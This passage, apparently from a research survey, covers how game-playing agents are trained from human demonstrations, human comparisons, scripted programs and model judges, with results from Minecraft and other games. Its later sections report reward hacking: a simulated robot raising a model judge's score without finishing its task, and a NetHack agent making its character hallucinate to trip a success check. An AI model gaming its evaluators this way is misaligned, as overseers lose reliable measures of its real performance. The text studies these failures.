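KAIROS also kept a cloning loss on the demonstrations and a KL penalty. The penalty compared each policy with the one from the previous round of training rather than with the original clone, so it limited sudden changes, but only the cloning loss countered gradual drift away from human play.

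KABasalt planned to stay closer to the standard procedure, starting with imitation and then training a reward model on preferences. The team spent much of its effort connecting VPT to two existing libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, whose interfaces were incompatible with it. The team was still developing its system after the competition.

Both teams won research prizes, but their agents scored 0.04 and 0.06 below the baseline. These gaps are too small to show that the agents were worse. Both did slightly better than the baseline at building houses and worse at building pens.

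#### Why they did not beat the baseline

Limited computing power would have been a serious obstacle for any method based on reinforcement learning. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the reinforcement learning behind VPT's best agents at about 230,000 hours of play. The BASALT teams had four days on an old graphics card for four tasks.

The small amount of feedback is a less complete explanation. In Atari, about 1,100 synthetic comparisons were enough to improve on imitation in most games, and ten hours of short clips would have given the Minecraft teams more comparisons than that for each task. But a short clip cannot show whether a house matches its village, and whole videos take much longer to judge.

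Immature software clearly held KABasalt back. Neither team's result isolates the effect of the method itself, because Milani and colleagues don't report how the agents played before and after training on comparisons. An agent that starts from VPT, imitates the demonstrations and then hardly changes during that training would score about the same as the baseline, however good its reward model is.

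The Playhouse agent improved greatly with far more feedback and computing, which suggests that small budgets and unfinished engineering were the main problems. Still, the competitions provide no evidence that the combined method works in Minecraft. Preference Goal Tuning later improved Minecraft agents on simpler tasks, but a program made almost all of its comparisons.

A useful test would be to train a cloned policy for several weeks using reinforcement learning with human comparisons, then have judges compare it with the original. Training a second copy for the same extra time with cloning alone would show whether the comparisons caused any improvement.

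### The released recordings and judgments

The organisers published the 2022 data so that others could run such tests. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with 26 million image-action pairs. The videos last 361 hours in total, although the competition paper mentions more than 600.

In about 95 percent of the episodes, the player ended the recording deliberately instead of dying or running out of time. The dataset counts these episodes as successes, but this label is only approximate. In one episode a player stopped after less than two seconds, probably by accident, and in 67 others a player found a cave and kept exploring.

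The data also includes the 3,049 comparisons, covering 17 agents, with the videos and the judges' written reasons. Judges answered more specific questions too, such as which player chose a better place for the waterfall. These answers show that GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as people but was much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture.

The answers to the detailed questions need careful interpretation. For example, the random agent did well at avoiding harm to the village because an agent that achieves nothing seldom damages anything. A reward model trained only on answers to that question would give high reward to doing nothing.

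Researchers can test a new agent in the same worlds and have people compare its videos with the published ones, without paying to have the old agents judged again. They could also train a reward model on the existing comparisons. But there are only about 760 comparisons per task, and they are between different agents' complete attempts, so they may not help much in judging the small differences between successive versions of one agent.

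### Newer agents on the same tasks

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues tested an agent called Mirror on the BASALT tasks. It learns from video of people playing, without using rewards, comparisons or the players' button presses.

1. A large video model, trained on Minecraft recordings and then on recordings of the task, looks at the agent's recent frames and generates the next 1.6 seconds as a skilled player might play them.
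2. A second network guesses which actions would produce that video, and the agent takes them with some random variation.
3. The second network trains on what actually happened, learning which action led from each real frame to the next.

Even failed attempts therefore provide correct training examples. If the agent doesn't yet know how to empty a bucket, the video model keeps proposing that step until a random action works.

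After five hours of this practice, Mirror did better than earlier learned agents at finding caves and making waterfalls. The table shows the percentage of attempts that met fixed success criteria. Each agent had 11 test worlds per task, so one world changes a score by about 9 percentage points.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror, second network trained on human actions | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
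| UniTeam | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STEVE-1 and GROOT (each) | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenHA (2025) | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JARVIS-VLA (2025) | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloned VPT | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GoUp, with scripts | 36 | 36 | 18 | 91 |
| People | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

KAIROS and the cloned VPT policy had identical results, which fits the judges' view in 2022 that the two agents were about equally good. JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, which use models trained on images and language, did no better than older agents. Learned agents still cannot build the pen or the house.

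Five hours of practice would fit easily into the competition's limits, but the video model would not. It has 14 billion parameters, and training it on general Minecraft play took about 4,700 hours of computing on NVIDIA H200s, which are far more powerful than a K80. Mirror's success shows that better use of demonstrations can help a great deal, but not whether human comparisons could improve such an agent further.

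Success rates also don't measure the qualities that made these tasks hard to score. GoUp's scripts built a house in 91 percent of the test worlds, close to the human rate of 100 percent. But when judges compared houses in 2022, GoUp scored 1.11, while the two human experts scored 2.28 and 2.34.

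## Replacing human players and human judges with models

Every method described so far needs people to play the game or judge the agent. Since 2025, developers have given much of this work to models and ordinary programs. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, first learns from human play, then learns new games with a Gemini model as its judge. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) still relies mainly on human players. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SCRIPT2PLAY, an agent that copies programs instead of people. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rewards and lets players choose a style during the game.

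| Agent | Who or what demonstrates | What decides which behaviour is good |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | People | Coded checks in familiar games, a Gemini model in new ones |
| Game-TARS | Mostly people | The action a human player took |
| SCRIPT2PLAY | Scripted programs | Coded checks |
| Coachable agents | Nobody | Reward formulas, with weights that the player sets |

### SIMA 2: human play first, then a model as judge

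SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model that takes screen images as input and produces keyboard and mouse commands. The SIMA Team fine-tuned it on human play from seven commercial games and three research environments, including the Playhouse. In some recordings, one person gave instructions while another played, and in others, players described their actions afterwards. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of recordings.

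The demonstrations made a large difference. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model completed 3.2 percent of the test tasks in these ten environments, and a larger Gemini model completed 7.0 percent.

The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check, for example by looking for a message on the screen. People suggested most of these tasks while exploring random points in the games. The team removed tasks that people could not finish within the time limit.

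In the familiar games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and nearly as often as experienced human players, but it was clearly weaker than people at combat and gathering resources. The human scores understate how well skilled people can play, because players often ran out of time and some time limits were as short as three seconds.

The team also tested two games not in the training data, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts in about 19 percent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 percent in ASKA. The team advises caution in comparing the agent with people, who tended to run out of time, while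 the agent tended to search badly.

#### How it learns a new game

SIMA 2 can then practise in a new game without further demonstrations.

1. A Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. Its written rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
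4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter can use the scores to choose skills that need more practice.

The SIMA Team's announcement describes this as learning without additional human-generated data, but the team had already adjusted the judge's rubric until its scores fitted human comparisons of a small set of recordings. The team reports no agreement rate on those recordings or on new ones, so the judge's accuracy is unknown.

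At first, the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds of practice, it scored at least 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same Gemini judge gave both the training and final scores. Only the agent had practised raising that judge's scores, so its higher average doesn't show that it played better than the people did.

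A second test in ASKA gives better evidence of progress, because its result depends on the game's rules rather than the judge's opinion. After the agent had practised tasks from the Gemini task setter, a person instructed it to work through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team also let the agent practise in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive worlds. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where the agent had not practised. The Gemini judge scored these attempts too.

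### Game-TARS: selecting thoughts by what the player did

Game-TARS learned from more than 20,000 hours of gameplay and was then fine-tuned on about 2,000 more. For part of the data, players said what they were thinking as they played, at least three times a minute. Software transcribed the speech and a language model cleaned up the transcripts, which gave the agent examples of reasoning as well as actions.

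Some players stopped playing while they talked, so their thoughts were matched with moments when they did nothing. Other thoughts were too vague to explain the next action. The researchers therefore had the agent generate new thoughts and kept only some of them.

The agent first predicts the next action without thinking. If the prediction differs from what the player did, the agent writes a thought and predicts again. The thought goes into the training data only if the new prediction matches the player's action. For example, a player chopping a tree might turn around because a zombie is approaching, while the agent, without thinking, predicts another chop. If the agent then writes that a zombie is close and predicts the turn, the researchers keep the thought. They discard it if the agent writes that it needs more wood and predicts another chop.

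The recorded human action determines which thoughts are kept, without an annotator or reward model. This is closer to cloning than to learning from comparisons, because it can never favour a better move than the player's. A thought with faulty reasoning can also pass if it leads to the key the player pressed.

The agent's success rate in Minecraft rose from 55 to 63 percent when it thought at selected moments, but dropped to 45 percent when it thought at every step. In the shooter Doom, the agent did best without thinking.

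Game-TARS also directly tests reweighting the cloning loss. More than 90 percent of the recorded actions repeated the previous one, so the researchers gave a new action a weight of 1, its first repetition 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on. The agent's accuracy on non-repeated actions rose from 12 to 39 percent, although its overall accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent. In play, its success rate in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5 to 22.2 percent, with smaller gains in other tasks. The weighting seems to have reduced causal confusion.

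Game-TARS beat human newcomers in two of four browser games that were new to it and came close in most of the others. The comparison used the agent's best result from at least five runs and the best human result from at least four people, and the games paused while the agent computed its next move.

### SCRIPT2PLAY: demonstrations from programs

Liu and colleagues removed human players from the demonstrations. For each skill, such as dodging or aiming at moving targets, a coding model writes a small Roblox game, along with one program to play it and another to check the result. The playing program can read the exact position of every object but must use the keyboard and mouse to act. A model with 4 billion parameters then learns to imitate the successful runs, given only the instruction and the current image.

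The games come with pairs of instructions for the same scene, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so the agent has to read the instruction. The researchers accept a game only if the playing program succeeds in at least 95 percent of tests and if the agent rarely succeeds by going for the wrong target or by using simple tricks, such as standing still or pressing random keys.

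The final collection contained 123.4 hours from 41 Roblox games and 26.9 hours of scripted play in Minecraft, or 150.3 hours in total. The researchers tested the agent on three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it measures | SCRIPT2PLAY | Best policy trained mainly on human play | Best general commercial model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHA | Percentage of Minecraft instructions completed, such as mining, crafting and killing monsters | 69.6 | 64.5 (about 22,000 hours) | 82.7 |
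| OmniGameArena | Average score, from 0 to 1, in five solo 3D games | 0.640 | 0.361 (1,600 hours) | 0.473 |
| ViZDoom | Average reward on four maps of the shooter Doom | 12.9 | 14.5 (about 22,000 hours) | 11.3 |

(The ViZDoom comparison leaves out a policy trained on the same four maps.)

SCRIPT2PLAY beat the policies trained on human play in two of the three benchmarks, using far less data. But on OpenHA, the general models Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1-Sol did even better. A year earlier, Gemini models without gameplay training had failed at nearly everything in the SIMA Team's tests. The two evaluations used different tasks, and the newer models may have seen gameplay in training, but agents may soon need fewer demonstrations just to become competent.

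#### Are scripted demonstrations better than human ones?

Liu and colleagues compared the two sources by training the same model on about 8.7 hours of either human or scripted play, with matching amounts for each of 429 Minecraft tasks. After five passes through the data, the scripted version succeeded 53.3 percent of the time on 136 tasks that neither version had practised, compared with 35.1 percent for the human version. A version trained on 40.4 hours of human play succeeded only 40.6 percent of the time, although it was the best at crafting and other menu tasks.

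The human data consisted of clips of about five seconds from ordinary play, labelled afterwards with the event they contained, while the scripted data came from complete, successful attempts at a stated task. People might have produced better data if they had been asked to carry out the same instructions efficiently, so the test doesn't show that programs produce better training data than people.

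The researchers also chose the mixture of skills partly based on what public benchmarks require. Their Roblox games include defending a line and defending a centre, as do two of the Doom maps, so the agent had practised similar tasks even though it had never seen Doom. Without any combat games in training, it scored zero in OmniGameArena's monster-shooting game.

The three benchmarks give an agent the same credit for an elegant solution as for a clumsy one, and none of the scores in the table depends on whether a human partner enjoyed playing with it. A scripted teacher works well for such tasks because a programmer can define success. But in the Playhouse, an agent trained on scripted scores did poorly when people judged its responses to their own requests.

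### Letting players choose a style

Capobianco and colleagues found a way for players to steer an agent without comparing clips. Their agents learn from the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \theta_i r_i$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards doing the task, each $r_i$ rewards one style, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. During training, the weights vary from episode to episode and the policy receives them as part of its input. Afterwards, a player can change the style by changing the weights, with no further training.

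In the action game Horizon Forbidden West, the agent learned 18 styles, including fighting at close range, setting traps and using particular weapons. When asked to change weapons, it switched after an average of 3.5 decisions, or 0.7 seconds. Some styles made it play worse. For example, its win rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about 40 percent as the weight for close combat rose.

Researchers had to write a reward formula for each style, and one formula produced cruder behavior than they intended. It rewarded the agent for removing parts from enemy machines, either by detaching or destroying them, and the agent learned to fire explosives that blew off several parts at once. A style such as "fight more cleverly" would be even harder to express as a formula, so comparisons remain useful for styles like this.

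### How often model judges agree with people

A model can judge every attempt, whereas human judging of long Minecraft videos was slow and expensive. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents playing small independent games, provides the best measurement of how accurately models judge gameplay. Six people rated the player's progress in 60 videos on a five-level scale. Ratings from a model with 9 billion parameters were within one level of a person's rating in 90.4 percent of comparisons, close to the 93.0 percent between two people. For two models from other developers, the figures were 77.3 and 81.2 percent.

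Agreement within one level is an easy standard, since two raters who chose levels at random would meet it 52 percent of the time. The raters also judged progress, which is more objective than style.

Researchers have also tested model judges on related kinds of video. *SWE-Game* (2026) evaluates coding agents that build games. A model that judged from video whether features worked reached 78 percent balanced accuracy, which gives working and faulty features equal weight, and missed about a quarter of the faults. Checks that ran the game's code reached 93 percent balanced accuracy. The model's scores for visual quality had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings, so models can match some human judgments of taste fairly well.

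Model judges can also rank agents correctly but score them too generously. In *WMEval* (2026), people and a model judged how well videos of generated 3D worlds matched their descriptions. The two rankings were nearly the same, but the model gave one of the weakest systems 0.78 out of 1, while people gave it 0.52. This kind of error can distort results that depend on a fixed pass mark, such as SIMA 2's score of 50, even when the ranking is right.

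Reinforcement learning also needs reliable scores for single attempts. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which tests agents that make videos by writing code, found that the average of three groups of model judges ranked nine systems almost exactly as people did (correlation 0.98). On single pairs of videos, the judges agreed with people only 73 percent of the time, excluding pairs where the judges tied or people had no clear preference. Mistakes on single pairs can cancel out over hundreds of videos, but an agent in training can learn to exploit them.

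### How agents exploit automatic judges

The clearest examples of agents exploiting model judges come from robotics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut while a model judged its success from images. The model often reported success too early. The robot's reward rose during training, but it never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) found that reward hacking was also the main reason for failure when GPT-5 and Gemini models supplied a robot's reward. The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when a task only looked nearly finished. When a judge trained specifically for this role failed, it was more often because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from, which is a safer kind of failure. Game videos contain many brief events and hidden objects, so similar mistakes are likely.

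Coded checks have loopholes too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in the dungeon game NetHack in which an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. The researchers had trained a reward model on a language model's opinions about what looks like progress. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, which surprised them. It had found a way to make its character hallucinate, which causes the game to draw creatures as other creatures. When something beside the character looked like the Oracle, the game's check recorded a success. The researchers suspect that the agent found this loophole because the learned reward had encouraged it to explore more widely.

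### What still needs a human standard

When a task has a definite result, people often only need to define success and look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues still wrote the skill descriptions and reviewed each new game's code and a short video, but this is far less work than recording thousands of hours of play.

When an agent is meant to play in a particular style, be enjoyable to play with or cooperate with people, its success depends partly on how people react to it. In Hanabi, for example, two copies of an agent can score well using hints that a human partner would misunderstand. A model judge may predict how people will react to such hints, but the prediction must be tested with people.

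A sensible compromise is to let a model score every attempt and have people compare a small, regularly updated sample, including the newest behaviour and the attempts the model rates highest. Where people disagree with the model, developers can correct its rubric before more training, as the SIMA Team did on a small scale before its agent began to practise. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* uses demonstrations to improve the judging model's instructions, so recordings of people can show that model what success looks like even when the agent no longer copies them.
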